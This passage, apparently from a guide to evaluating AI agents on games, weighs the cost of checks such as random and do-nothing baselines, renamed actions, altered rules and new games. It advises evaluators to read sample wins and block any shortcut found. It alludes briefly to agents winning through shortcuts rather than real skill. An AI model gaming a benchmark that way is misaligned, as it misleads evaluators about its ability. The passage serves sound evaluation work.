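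Few evaluators can afford every method. Random and do-nothing agents cost almost nothing to run because they don't call a language model. Renaming actions or recolouring objects requires a little programming and another set of runs. Changing the rules costs more because people have to check that the new version is still solvable, and inventing games that no developer has practised costs the most. An evaluator with a small budget should start with the random and do-nothing agents, then read a random sample of wins and design the first variant to block any shortcut found in them.
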